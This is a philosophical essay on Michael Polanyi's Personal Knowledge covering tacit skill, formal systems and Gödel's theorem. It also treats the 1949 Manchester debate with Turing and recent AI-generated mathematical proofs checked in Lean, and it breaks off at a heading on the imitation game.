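# Michael Polanyi's Personal Knowledge (1958) on machines, formal systems and the knowing person

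## The book and its evidence from scientific practice

*Personal Knowledge* (1958) is the major philosophical work of Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian who qualified as a physician, made his name as a physical chemist and came to philosophy late. In it he examines what scientific knowledge consists of and what entitles anyone to hold it. He argues that a person's skill, judgment and conviction enter into all knowing, in mathematics and physics as much as in medicine, and that no set of rules can replace them. From this he concludes that a computing machine is a tool whose operations mean something only to a mind that relies on it, arguing partly from the limits of formal systems and partly from a definition of machines by their purpose. The book starts with what scientists, doctors, craftsmen and cyclists do, and its later arguments depend on what he thought he had learned from them.

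### From the lectures to the book

By the 1940s Polanyi was writing on economics and politics alongside chemistry. Mullins, in *An Introduction to Michael Polanyi's Gifford Lectures*, traces his turn to philosophy to two causes. One was the totalitarianism and violence he had seen in Europe, which he came to regard as a result of modern ideas. The other was his quarrel with a British movement that wanted to replace pure science with applied science that served social goals. In May 1947 the University of Aberdeen invited him to give the Gifford Lectures, a prestigious Scottish series on natural religion, loosely understood. The work went badly at first, and he postponed three times and offered to resign. In March 1948 he exchanged his chair of chemistry at Manchester for a position in social science. He gave ten lectures in May and early June 1951 and ten more in November 1952, under the title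 "Commitment: In Quest of a Post-Critical Philosophy". He used "post-critical" to describe a philosophy that would follow several centuries of thought that, in his view, had overvalued doubt and explicitness and undervalued skill.

The book came out on 20 June 1958. Polanyi wrote in the acknowledgements that his views had not essentially changed since the lectures, and that he had kept large parts of them unchanged. Judging by the lecture titles on the Polanyi Society's website, he presented the philosophical program in the first series ("The Fiduciary Mode", "The Self-Destruction of Objectivism", several lectures on doubt) and most of the material from science in the second ("Chance", "Order", "Skills and Connoisseurship", "Two Kinds of Awareness"). The book reverses this order. Part One, "The Art of Knowing", has chapters on objectivity, probability, order and skills. Part Two, "The Tacit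 Component", deals with what lies behind speech and problem-solving, and with the passions and communities that keep research going. Part Three, "The Justification of Personal Knowledge", takes up the right to hold beliefs that nobody can prove, and Part Four, "Knowing and Being", extends the account to living things and their evolution. Readers therefore meet most of the cases before the doctrine, and can judge how far the cases support it.

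### The personal coefficient

Polanyi argues against the view that ideal knowledge is detached and fully explicit, which he calls objectivism. On this view, the knower adds nothing of his own and could in principle write down everything he knows for anyone else to check. In his preface, Polanyi grants that the ideal of detachment is perhaps harmless in the exact sciences, because scientists there disregard it, but he thinks it does damage in biology, psychology and sociology.

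Polanyi opposed this with what he called the personal coefficient. He writes that "the act of knowing includes an appraisal" (p. 17), which shapes all factual knowledge. In the preface he insists that this contribution is a vital part of knowledge, not an imperfection in it.

Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, retells one of Polanyi's plainest examples, in which an astronomer uses Newton's laws to predict where a planet will be. He puts instrument readings into the formulae, computes a position and compares it with fresh readings, which rarely match it exactly. The gap may come from the instrument or an undiscovered body, or it may mean nothing, and Newton's laws do not determine which. Even if the statistical theory of errors supplies a rule for this, somebody still has to decide that the rule suits this telescope and this night's readings. I think the example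 is hard to dispute as evidence that judgment has a place in even the most exact of sciences, though it leaves open how large that place is.

### Attending from and attending to

To explain how a person makes such appraisals, Polanyi borrowed from Gestalt psychology, the school that studied how people perceive wholes rather than separate parts. In his stock example, a man driving in a nail watches the nail and uses the feeling of the hammer in his palm to guide the next stroke, without watching that feeling. Polanyi calls the man's awareness of the nail focal and his awareness of the hammer subsidiary, and holds that the two exclude each other (page 56). A pianist who shifts her attention from the music to her fingers grows clumsy, and recovers by turning her mind back to the piece.

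This is one reason why Polanyi thought skills unspecifiable, meaning that nobody can fully state them as particulars or rules. Often the performer does not know the particulars, and someone who knows them all may still lack the skill. Polanyi observes that a medical student can memorize the bones, arteries, nerves and organs without understanding how they are arranged inside a body.

The pianist example, however, proves less than Polanyi wanted. She cannot attend to her fingers and play well at the same time, but someone else could film her hands and describe every movement. Her inability to describe the skill while using it does not show that the skill cannot be described at all, and Polanyi uses the word "unspecifiable" for both.

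### Why personal does not mean subjective

If every act of knowing contains a personal appraisal, why should anyone else accept what one person claims to know? Polanyi answers that knowing involves commitment, in which a person responsibly accepts something as true at the risk of being wrong. Commitment includes universal intent, the claim that what one accepts as true holds for everybody.

Polanyi's chapter on order gives the example of white pebbles that spell out a welcome to passengers on the lawn of a Welsh railway station. A traveler concludes that a thoughtful station master arranged them. He could be mistaken, but he is making a claim about the pebbles that he expects any other passenger to accept, rather than reporting a mood. In *The Personal And The Subjective*, Marjorie Grene, the philosopher who worked with Polanyi on the book for years, notes his remark in this chapter that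 orderly patterns are not subjective unless they are mistaken. She finds the same contrast in his treatment of appetite and intellectual passion. A meal satisfies only the person who eats it, whereas a discovery leaves behind knowledge that others can enjoy.

Grene also concedes that Polanyi used "subjective" in two ways. He mostly used it for experience that is passive and merely one's own, and that makes no claim beyond itself. At other times he meant the part of a commitment that makes it mine, and then the personal seems to include the subjective rather than oppose it. In the first sense, Polanyi's position implies that only the subjective is certain, since anyone who claims to have grasped something real can be wrong about it. Grene accepts this odd consequence.

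Polanyi acknowledged this on page 214, where he says he wrote the book so that he might hold firmly to what he believed true while knowing "that it might conceivably be false". Ray (2009), in *Rethinking Polanyi's Concept of Tacit Knowledge*, quotes that line against him, and critics have continued to charge the book with subjectivism. Universal intent distinguishes a claim about the world from a report of a feeling, but it can't distinguish a true claim from a false one, because people also hold false beliefs with universal intent.

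### The cyclist

The chapter on skills opens with the thesis that a skilled performer succeeds by observing rules "which are not known as such to the person following them" (page 49). Swimmers, for example, stay afloat by regulating their breath, mostly without realizing it. The more famous example is the cyclist, who turns the handlebars to the left when starting to fall to the left. The resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. Polanyi gives the rule that, for a given angle of unbalance, the curvature of each turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed (page 50).

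The rule follows from balancing two torques. Gravity tips a leaning rider over with a strength proportional to g sin θ, where θ is the lean from the vertical and g the acceleration of gravity. Seen from the bicycle, a turn of radius r at speed v produces a centrifugal force that acts the other way, in proportion to (v²/r) cos θ. The two cancel when

r = v² / (g tan θ).

At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius of the balancing curve is about 19 meters at 4 meters per second and about 75 meters at 8 meters per second, so doubling the speed quadruples the radius. To come upright rather than just hold the lean, a rider must steer a little tighter than this curve. Every competent cyclist does this, though hardly any could write down the formula. In a later article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi adds that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how he keeps his balance and still be able to cycle.

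The formula also would not teach anyone to ride. A beginner cannot measure the lean, square the speed and set the handlebars before falling. Polanyi also says that the rule leaves out other factors that matter in practice, and later physics supports him. According to the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding*, the centrifugal force becomes too weak to hold up the rider at very low speed. (At 1 meter per second and the same lean, the formula gives a circle of about 1.2 meters in radius.) A force that depends on how fast the rider turns the handlebars then takes over. Polanyi regards such rules as maxims, useful only to people who can already fit them into their practice.

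Yet the physicists who found the missing factor could state it, which counts against taking the case as proof that the skill can't be put into words. A second difficulty is that part of what looks like the rider's skill comes from the bicycle's steering geometry. *Bicycle stability in no hands riding*, a letter in *Physics Today*, describes how the front wheel touches the ground some 5 centimeters behind the point where the steering axis meets it. When the bicycle leans, the ground's push on the wheel therefore turns the handlebars toward the lean, and this also keeps a riderless bicycle up. If a riderless bicycle can conform to the rule, then conforming to a rule without knowing it is not evidence of a mind. Polanyi also needs the point that a rider is trying to do something and can fail at it.

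### The bulb machine

For his industrial example, Polanyi recalls watching a new machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs that had been imported into Hungary (p. 52). It failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, while its exact counterpart was working successfully in Germany. Polanyi knew the trade; Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, counts him as a critical contributor to the patent for the krypton lamp. He concluded that even modern industries depend on "indefinable knowledge", and later in the book he extends the point to the manufacture of cloth and steel.

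This is stronger evidence than the cyclist in one respect. The two factories had the same equipment, so something else must have made the difference. But Polanyi tells the story in one sentence, which is too little to show that the Hungarians lacked a skill. Their glass might have had a different composition, or their gas a different pressure. Even if the German operators did know something the Hungarians did not, it may have been a setting that no one had bothered to write down. The machine's failure is good evidence that the instructions were incomplete, but one failed year in one factory cannot show whether anyone could have completed them.

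### The connoisseur

Polanyi then moves from skills of doing to connoisseurship, the skill of judging. Wine tasters and tea blenders tell apart qualities they cannot define, and he thought they could pass on the ability only by example. His example closest to science comes from medicine. A doctor cannot recognize an abnormal heart sound just from reading about it. He has to listen to patients with and without it, while an expert tells him which are which, until he can hear the difference himself. In the next chapter Polanyi describes a student learning to read chest X-rays, who at first sees little besides the heart and ribs and cannot follow the experts' comments. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see the details of the lungs.

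Polanyi wrote that an apprentice who watches a master picks up rules "which are not explicitly known to the master himself" (page 53). He argued that because such an art survives only through personal contact, it matters where scientists do research and with whom they trained. Grene takes this as evidence that he did not think science was a matter of private whim, because a tradition limits the people who work in it.

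The connoisseur is the best example of skill without stated rules, because others can check the expert's result even though he cannot say how he reached it. Understanding Society's *Tacit knowledge* (2009), a blog post on the book, connects this with Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who in 1972 attacked the attempt to build intelligent programs by codifying experts' knowledge as rules. Polanyi's examples are a serious objection to that method, because a programmer cannot copy down rules that the radiologist cannot state.

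Polanyi's examples of skill have much less force against a machine that does not need the rules stated. The doctor in his example learns from cases that an expert has labeled, some with the symptom and some without. His cyclist and swimmer learn by "unconscious trial and error" (p. 62). An engineer can train a machine in either way. A reader of the Understanding Society post made this point in the comments, noting that computer vision was already making progress at identifying tumors in X-rays, with models that can be quite explicit even if they translate badly into ordinary language. Polanyi could still deny that such a machine knows what a tumor is, but his example of the X-ray student does not support that denial, because it shows only that people acquire the skill without being able to state it. He needed an argument about what rules can do, whether a person or a machine applies them,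 and he turned to mathematical logic for it.

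## The argument from logic and Gödel's theorem

Mathematics should be the hardest place to find a personal coefficient. In the early twentieth century, logicians tried to express mathematics as a formal system, a fixed set of symbols and axioms with exact rules for deriving new formulas. A computer can follow such rules. Polanyi answered that a formal system proves nothing until a person makes it work. In 1949 he also believed that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel showed that the mind could do something no computer could. His answer about formal systems has held up better than his appeal to Gödel.

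### The map of England

Polanyi did not object to formalism as such. In *Rules of Rightness*, a lecture he gave in Chicago in February 1954, he described a rough map of England showing only the 200 largest towns. To draw it, a mapmaker needs 400 numbers, a latitude and a longitude for each town. A reader can then find a route between any two towns. There are about 20,000 such routes (200 × 200 / 2), or 19,900 excluding trips from a town to itself. Polanyi estimated that a route includes about fifty places on average, so the map yields about a million items of information, 2,500 times as many as went into it.

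A printed list of the same 400 numbers holds as much information as the map, but nobody could plan a journey by looking at it. The map helps because a person can take it in at a glance, which Polanyi called an informal operation on the symbols. In algebra, the gain comes from formal operations. If Paul's age is one year less than twice Peter's, and Paul is four years older than Peter, anyone can write x = 2y − 1 and x − y = 4, solve them mechanically, and translate the result back into "Paul is nine and Peter is five".

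Polanyi remarked in passing that an electronic computer could probably find the routes from the bare list. This is a larger concession than he made it sound. The map example shows that a good notation is good for someone, but a machine can find the routes without looking at a map.

### The semantic functions

Polanyi's main argument is on pages 257 to 261 of the book, and much of it appears almost word for word in the Chicago lecture. Someone who formalizes a branch of mathematics chooses some undefined terms, lays down axioms, and sets rules for writing new formulas from old ones. The purpose is to keep psychology out, so the terms are meant to be mere marks on paper, the axioms need not seem self-evident to anyone, and a proof is a series of permitted moves.

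Polanyi thought every step still depended on psychology. Someone has to recognize a mark as the same mark each time it appears and learn its use from ordinary speech and examples. Someone has to understand an axiom as asserting something, so that some things satisfy it and others don't. A series of permitted moves is a proof only if it convinces someone that whatever satisfies the axioms also satisfies the theorem. Polanyi called these acts the semantic functions of the formal system. They are commitments, since a person can be mistaken in any of them.

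One could try to formalize the semantic functions too, for instance by writing exact rules for recognizing the marks. Polanyi agreed that this is possible, but held that the enlarged system would depend on new unformalized acts. He thought it legitimate to replace informal acts with "more limited and obvious" ones (page 259), but nonsense to try to eliminate them all. In the lecture he compared that attempt to a Hungarian transport minister who tried to stop the last carriages of trains from swaying by ordering the last carriage taken off every train.

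This is a convincing account of what people do with formal systems. Nobody can consult a further rule for applying every rule, so at some point a person using a system must act without one. But it does not follow that only a mind can do this. A computer adding two numbers does not look up how to apply its addition rule either, because its circuits carry the rule out. Polanyi would say that the circuits do not mean anything by it. That may be true, but the regress of rules does not prove it.

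### A true sentence that the system cannot prove

Gödel's theorem seemed to support a stronger argument. The German mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to find axioms from which exact rules would settle every mathematical question. Gödel proved in 1931 that no such axioms exist even for the arithmetic of whole numbers.

Take a formal system T that contains ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never yields both a statement and its negation. Gödel gave every formula and every proof in T a number. "This is a proof of that formula" then becomes a statement about two numbers, which T can check by calculation. With this device he constructed a sentence of arithmetic, G, for which one can prove in T:

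G if and only if T contains no proof of G.

Suppose T contained a proof of G. The proof would have a number, and by calculating with that number one could prove in T that a proof of G exists. By the equivalence above, T would then prove not-G as well as G, and so would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it contains no proof of G, which is the condition under which G is true.

Adding G to the axioms does not make the system complete. The new system, T + G, trivially proves G, but it has a Gödel sentence of its own, G₁. The system T + G + G₁ has another, and so on without end. If the axioms of T are true of the whole numbers, so is every sentence added in this way.

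Koellner (2018) explains why many people thought Gödel's theorem proved something about minds. Formal systems correspond to Turing machines, the abstract computers that the mathematician Alan Turing defined in the 1930s. Each such system has truths it cannot prove, but people looking at it from outside appear able to see that they are true.

### The notes of September 1949

Polanyi drew that conclusion in notes dated 13 September 1949, which Blum (2010) published from the archive in Chicago in *Michael Polanyi*. He began by equating what a computing machine can do with what a formal procedure can do. He then argued that reflecting on how we showed that G is undecidable compels us to accept that it is true, and that we can repeat this forever. He concluded that nobody could formalize this inexhaustible way of discovering mathematical truths, so only a human mind could follow it. He wrote,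 "I regard this argument as conclusive."

He then drew on the work of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown that no consistent formal language can contain a word "true" that applies to all its own sentences. If a language did, it could include the sentence "This sentence is not true", which would be true if it were not true and not true if it were. A logician therefore needs a richer language, called a metalanguage, to discuss the truth of sentences in the original one. Polanyi inferred that minds exceed every formal language, since people can always reflect on the truth of what they have just said.

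Polanyi took from Kant the argument that people can practise judgment but cannot be taught it, because a rule for deciding whether something falls under a rule would itself need judgment to apply it. As evidence, he cited attempts to bind judges to a strict application of the law in France and Switzerland, where a body of interpretation grew up around the law anyway. He concluded that nobody can build judgment into a machine, because nobody can teach it. This last step is weak because Kant allowed for practice, and engineers can let a machine practise.

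The notes end by drawing a large conclusion from a theorem about arithmetic. Polanyi denied that the brain, if it works like a machine, can determine the mind. If the brain does determine the mind, he wrote, it must obey laws that nobody had yet conceived.

Someone else wrote objections on Polanyi's typescript, and Blum thinks the handwriting could be Turing's. Polanyi had claimed that his procedure could not be formalized. The reader objected that this holds only within the same language, and that one can formalize the metalanguage. Polanyi had also written that our minds are not limited as formal languages are, and the reader answered that they are, or "we get into the paradoxes". This second objection seems right. English has no rule against "This sentence is not true", and a person who tries to decide whether it is true reaches the same contradiction. People escape it as Tarski described,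 by moving to another level of language.

### Newman's reply

Polanyi had prepared the notes for a discussion that the philosophy department at Manchester held on 27 October 1949. Turing came, along with Max Newman, the professor of pure mathematics, and the neurologists Geoffrey Jefferson and J. Z. Young. A member of the department took rough minutes, which were published much later in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, credited to Turing and others. They begin with Newman replying to Polanyi that the sentences outside the system follow a definite rule, so a machine can produce them.

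He was right, because Gödel's construction is a recipe that a program can follow. Given a description of the axioms of T, a program can write out G, add it to the axioms, and start again with T + G. It can also combine the whole infinite series into one system, since a single rule lists all its axioms. That system has another Gödel sentence, so the machine has not reached the end, and neither has any person. Turing had studied such extensions in a 1939 paper. As Blum shows, he thought Gödel had ended the hope of replacing all intuitive judgment in mathematics with a finite number of rules. Turing could hold this and still agree with Newman, because even if no one set of rules covers all of mathematics, it does not follow that a person can.

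According to the minutes, Polanyi next stressed the semantic function, which he said could not be formalized. He continued this argument in his later writing. In 1951 he reworked the notes into a short article on cybernetics, and Mullins (2023), in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, finds in it the "unformalised supplements" that a person brings to a deductive system. In Chicago, Polanyi set out the limits of formalization without referring to Gödel.

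Polanyi uses Gödel's theorem again in the book, but gives it a smaller role. He grants on page 261 that a machine could construct Gödel sentences indefinitely and assert them as new axioms, and he credits the point to Turing. He now uses the theorem to illustrate how someone who reflects on a system comes to accept more than it contains. He still denies that anyone could give a machine a skill that no one can specify. By 1958, then, he had largely withdrawn the argument he had called conclusive in 1949, and a reader who knows only the book could miss how much he had given up.

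### Turing's answer and what the person adds

A year after the discussion, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) answered what he called the mathematical objection. In his version, a computer that answers yes-or-no questions is given a description of a second machine and asked whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. For any such computer, the description can be chosen so that the computer answers wrongly or not at all.

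Turing accepted this result but denied that it showed people to be superior to machines. He argued that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He also pointed out that people often give wrong answers, and that finding a question one machine cannot answer correctly does not defeat all machines at once, since another may be able to answer it.

A further fact about Gödel's theorem weakens the case for human superiority. The proof that G is true if T is consistent uses only arithmetic, and for the usual systems one can carry it out inside T. If Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence stating that T is consistent, then T contains a proof of:

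if Con(T), then G.

So T can prove that Con(T) implies G, but by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A person who asserts G follows the same reasoning as T and supplies the missing premise, Con(T), by trusting that T is consistent.

Trust in a formal system's consistency is sometimes misplaced. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a system meant to ground arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Someone who had added that sentence as a truth seen from outside the system would have been wrong.

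This should have suited Polanyi better than his original proof. He had written in 1949 that we are compelled to accept G, but someone who doubts T is not compelled to accept it. Those who accept G do so because they understand the axioms and believe them, which makes their acceptance a commitment in Polanyi's sense. The theorem provides an unusually exact example of such a commitment, because it identifies the sentence that the person has to take on trust.

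Gödel's theorem does not support Polanyi's claim about machines. An engineer can program a machine to add Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, to its axioms, and it will then prove the Gödel sentence G just as the person does. To outdo a given machine, a person would have to know that it is consistent, and nobody knows that about a program of a few million lines. Polanyi could reply that the machine does not trust anything when it adds an axiom. He may be right, but then the difference lies in what trusting is, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that.

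The argument also applies only to a machine that never asserts a falsehood. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, such as an electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, which a computer in perfect order can make when it guesses from experience. The Gödel argument doesn't work against a machine that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them. At Manchester, Turing had described such a machine, which would run into a contradiction and go back to look for the cause. When Jefferson asked whether human beings do this kind of thing, Turing replied that mathematicians do.

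### Could a machine have written Gödel's paper?

Newman did not think logic could settle the matter. He suggested testing instead whether a machine could produce Gödel's original paper, since that seemed to need "an original set of syntheses". Following Gödel's procedure is routine, but Gödel first had to invent it.

A case to compare with this came on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture states that waves can focus very sharply only for short periods, so they are typically far less concentrated than at their peak. Three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The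 model's proof covers every dimension, and its key step is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version in the proof checker Lean the next day.

This counts as the work of a computing machine under Polanyi's 1949 definition, because a language model on a digital computer handles symbols according to exact rules. People had worked on the conjecture for 35 years, so the model was not repeating a known argument. Machines can now find new constructions, whether or not they do so in the way mathematicians do, so the claim that mathematical innovation is beyond any machine is false.

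Gödel, like the model, was answering someone else's question. Sogge had already stated the problem that the model solved, and Hilbert had asked whether the axioms were complete. Gödel invented a way of turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. The difference is that his device changed how logicians thought about their whole subject, and it is too early to know whether the auxiliary equation will do anything similar for the study of waves.

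The case also does not test the ability to recognize an interesting topic, because mathematicians had picked this one long before the model was built. In a footnote to his 1939 paper, which Blum quotes, Turing set this ability aside, calling it "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others". A fairer test of it would be whether a machine could pose a question that nobody had asked and that other mathematicians then found worth years of work.

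OpenAI called its manuscripts a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to help turn them into scientific understanding. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complained that a different OpenAI proof introduced its crucial idea deep in the paper, without emphasis, and that the Lean version gave him no understanding. Polanyi might have liked the remark, since he held that a proof has to convince someone. But it concerns what a reader got out of the paper. Human authors also bury their best ideas, and readers don't take that as evidence that the authors had no ideas.

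### Accepting what the checker has checked

Lean is close to the ideal that Polanyi called nonsensical. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one, with the aim of removing expertise and persuasion. This works for the steps. A mathematician can accept the local smoothing theorem because of its Lean proof without following the argument, but must trust a program that checks arguments of every kind.

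Blum (2009), in *The Immortality of the Intellect Revived*, quotes Polanyi's phrase for handing a calculation to a machine, "shifting confidence" (page 260). The phrase fits Lean well, because confidence moves from a long and difficult argument to the checker and its few assumptions. These usually include the axiom of choice, which lets one select a member from each of infinitely many collections even when no rule determines which. Most mathematicians accept the axiom, but some do not, and checking a proof in Lean cannot settle the disagreement.

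The other thing left to judge is whether the formal statement matches the original conjecture. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review of earlier OpenAI proofs by the company noze, notes that Lean guarantees a proof of the statement as someone has written it in Lean. If that person mistranslates the conjecture named in the title, Lean does not detect the mistake, and the result is a true theorem about something else. The question arose with the several hundred results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42 percent of them had complete Lean certificates, and that people had yet to compare the formal statements with the original problems.

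These are the semantic functions under other names, and Polanyi was right to expect that formalization would reduce them but not eliminate them. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's staff take on a further part of what Polanyi calls commitment by accepting responsibility for the correctness of proofs whose arguments a model had generated.

Machines are taking over some of the translation, however. In September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reports, a group of AI agents at the company Anthropic formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and about 13 million lines of code, and experts judged that it had worked. Another machine could compare such translations with the originals, but people would then have to decide whether to trust that machine, as Polanyi's regress implies. The regress shows that whoever relies on a proof must accept something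 unproved, but it does not rule out a machine doing the accepting, unless only a person can accept something.

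## The argument that a machine is a tool

On pages 261 to 264, Polanyi argues that a machine cannot accept or mean anything. His reason is that something counts as a machine only because some person has a purpose for it. He bases this on an analysis of machines in general, which he applies to clocks and steam boilers as well as computers.

### Mind, machine and purpose

Polanyi places every machine in the middle of a three-part scheme:

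mind — machine — functions and purposes that the mind has in view

In his 1954 Chicago lecture, Polanyi gave the example of anti-aircraft predictors, early computers that worked out the course of a plane and of the shell once a gunner had set the sights. In the scheme, the gunner comes first, the predictor second, and the plane he wants to hit third. The currents and turning parts inside the predictor amount to a calculation about a plane because the gunner interprets them that way, and the same movements could equally represent the path of a thrown ball.

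The gunner could also judge the plane's course by eye, if less accurately. Polanyi stresses that a person can perform feats of intelligence with or without a machine, while a machine can work only as "the extension of a person's body under the control of his mind". A computer needs someone to perform the semantic functions of identifying and understanding its symbols.

Blum takes the central sentence, "a machine is a machine only for someone who relies on it", from page 262. Polanyi adds in brackets that the reliance may be actual or hypothetical. He needs to allow hypothetical reliance because a predictor that keeps tracking a plane after its gunner has died is doing exactly what it did before. But this weakens the argument, because if it is enough that someone could rely on the machine, no mind has to take part while it runs.

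A tool can also have a mind. An employer who hires a clerk to work out tables uses the clerk as an instrument, but the clerk still thinks. Polanyi came close to saying this in Chicago, where he imagined a psychologist who found the mechanism by which someone solves a type of problem and then used that person like a computing machine. To show that a computer is only a tool, Polanyi has to show that it has no purposes besides ours.

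At Manchester in 1949, someone asked whether one can put a purpose into a machine. Turing thought one could, and defined purpose as the "use of previous combinations plus trial and error". In a comment that Blum reprints, Wolfe Mays, a philosopher who was there, later objected that such a device has a purpose only because a human being programmed it in. The purpose may come from the programmer, but people also get many of their purposes from parents and teachers, and those purposes are still their own.

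### The clock and the patent

Polanyi begins his analysis of machines with a person who finds one without knowing what it is for. Suppose it is a clock, and the person makes an exact physical and chemical map of it. Polanyi grants that the person could use the map to predict every position the parts could take in a wide variety of circumstances. But the person could not tell from the map which positions occur when the clock is working properly and which occur when it has broken down disastrously.

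A pendulum clock shows this with numbers. One full swing takes a time

T = 2π √(L / g),

where L is the length of the pendulum and g the acceleration of gravity. A pendulum 0.994 meters long takes two seconds. If the room warms by 10 degrees Celsius, a steel rod grows about 0.012 percent longer, each swing takes about 0.006 percent more time, and the clock loses roughly five seconds a day. The same formula gives the correct rate and the slow one. Whether the slow one is a fault depends on whether the clock hangs in a kitchen or an observatory.

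The map lacks what Polanyi called the operational principle, the account of how the parts work together to achieve the purpose. In a clock, weights drive the mechanism, a pendulum controls its speed by releasing the escapement at each swing, and hands show the time. He took patents as his model of such an account. Someone drafting a broad patent avoids naming materials and sizes unless they are essential, so that the patent covers a brass clock as well as a wooden one. Polanyi compared this to a rule of algebra, which holds for any numbers put into it.

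An operational principle also sets a standard. When a boiler bursts or a crankshaft snaps, the machine departs from the principle that defines it. The principle cannot explain the failure, but an engineer can, by pointing to strain in the metal or corrosion. Polanyi therefore classes operational principles with the rules of logic and law as rules of rightness, which account for success and never for failure (pp. 328–332). In his view, physics and chemistry cannot identify either success or failure.

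From this he drew a distinction between reasons and causes. There is a reason for the weight in a clock, since the clock can't run without it, but rust in the works has only a cause. Likewise, a mathematician gives reasons for each step of a correct proof, but a mistake in a proof needs a psychological explanation. Personal bias might similarly explain a judge's mistake. Polanyi thought it meaningless to ask for the causes of a theorem.

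Physics can still show that an operational principle is wrong. In 1663 the Marquis of Worcester described a wheel with descending weights that were supposed to keep it turning forever. Anyone who believes in the conservation of energy can say that it will not work, but only after learning what it was meant to do.

Polanyi is right that the physical map does not show what a clock is for, but he goes too far when he says that it establishes nothing essential to the clock's operation. It would show a hand that goes round twice a day at a nearly constant rate, which is strong evidence that the clock keeps time. If the map covered the whole house, one could predict from it that the owner looks at the hands before leaving for a train and calls a repairer when they stop. The map would include the facts that make the clock broken, though not the word "broken". Polanyi's argument shows that physics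 has no concept of failure, but it leaves open whether the physical facts settle what counts as a failure.

The argument also applies to things that are nobody's tools. A heart can fail, and a doctor who calls it diseased is using a rule of rightness. Polanyi accepts this, and writes that a complete physical and chemical map of a frog would tell us nothing about it as a frog unless we already knew it as one. But hearts served frogs long before there were biologists to study them. Polanyi replies that a living thing has its own standards. If so, having a proper way of working does not make something a tool, and he still has to show that a computer could never have standards of its own.

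### The neurologist's own mind

Polanyi next turned the scheme on the sciences of the mind. Neurologists, he said, assume that the nervous system, working by the known laws of physics and chemistry, determines everything we attribute to a person's mind. Psychologists were similarly trying to reduce their subject to explicit relations between measurable variables. A neurologist who describes someone in this way stands in another three-part arrangement:

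neurologist's mind — neurological model of the subject — purposes the neurologist attributes to the subject

The neurologist does not use the model for his own purposes, as the gunner does, but he has to understand it, weigh the evidence for it and decide that it is correct. The model does not allow for such acts. Polanyi concluded that the neurologist was using powers of judgment that he denied to the person he described. In Chicago, Polanyi excused this in a physiologist who records reflexes or a psychiatrist who watches an epileptic seizure. But he said that between two people who meet on equal terms, neither may claim a power of judgment that he denies to the other.

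This is a good objection to anyone who says that nobody judges correctly and there are only nerve cells firing, since such a person could give no reason for believing him. But Polanyi wanted to show more. Because every model of a mechanism leaves out judgment, he concluded again, as he had in 1949, that no mechanism could represent or determine a mind.

His own example of a clock shows why that doesn't follow. A physical description of the clock leaves out timekeeping, yet the parts it describes keep the time. In the same way, a description of nerve cells could leave out judgment even if those cells do the judging. Polanyi tried to defend his conclusion by saying that a causal account of thought, if offered as exhaustive, would rule out correct inferences. But a neurologist can hold that physical causes fix every movement of a person's body without holding that nothing else is true of the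 person.

In chapter 11, Polanyi conceded that a machine complex enough to develop conscious thought might be conceivable. He thought that its thoughts would accompany its operations without influencing them, as if Shakespeare's thoughts had had no effect on his plays. He admitted that he could not refute this picture, but wrote, "I am committed to a different belief." A mechanist can also reject the picture, by holding that Shakespeare's thinking was something his brain did and therefore affected the plays, just as a pendulum affects the hands of a clock.

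Heder's *Knowing your robot* (2026) describes Polanyi's philosophy as using a theory of emergence to reject the choice between monism and dualism. In this theory, a higher level follows its own principles without breaking the laws of the level below. But Polanyi's clock also works this way, so this kind of emergence cannot be what separates people from machines.

### "Fully specifiable"

Polanyi had defended the difference between mind and machine more directly in the 1949 discussion. Turing remarked that when he adds up numbers on a blackboard, he consciously follows one set of rules while his neural mechanism unconsciously follows another. Polanyi took him to be suggesting that someone could eventually specify the semantic function, and objected that "a machine is fully specifiable, while a mind is not". Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified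 it yet. He added that it would be impossible to find the program inserted into even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

In his 1950 paper Turing gave the example of a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its reply to an untried number. The program consisted of exact rules, although an observer could not work them out from its behavior. So if nobody can find the rules behind what a person does, that is not evidence that there are none.

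Polanyi replied that we cannot decide logical problems by empirical methods. He said that whatever terms we used to specify the operations of the mind, we would not have specified the mind, and that to accept someone as a person is to accept functions that remain unspecified. Mays thought that Turing was identifying the mind with the brain, whereas Polanyi had said only that the mind was unspecifiable.

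Turing and Polanyi seem to have disagreed about what a specification is. Turing meant a set of rules from which the behavior follows. Polanyi also wanted to know what the behavior means, and for a clock he found that meaning in its operational principle. Nobody had either for the brain in 1949, but Polanyi gave Turing no reason to think nobody ever would. Polanyi was saying that treating someone as a person is different from predicting what that person will do. That is true, but a scientist with a complete set of rules for the brain could agree.

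### The footnote on the imitation game

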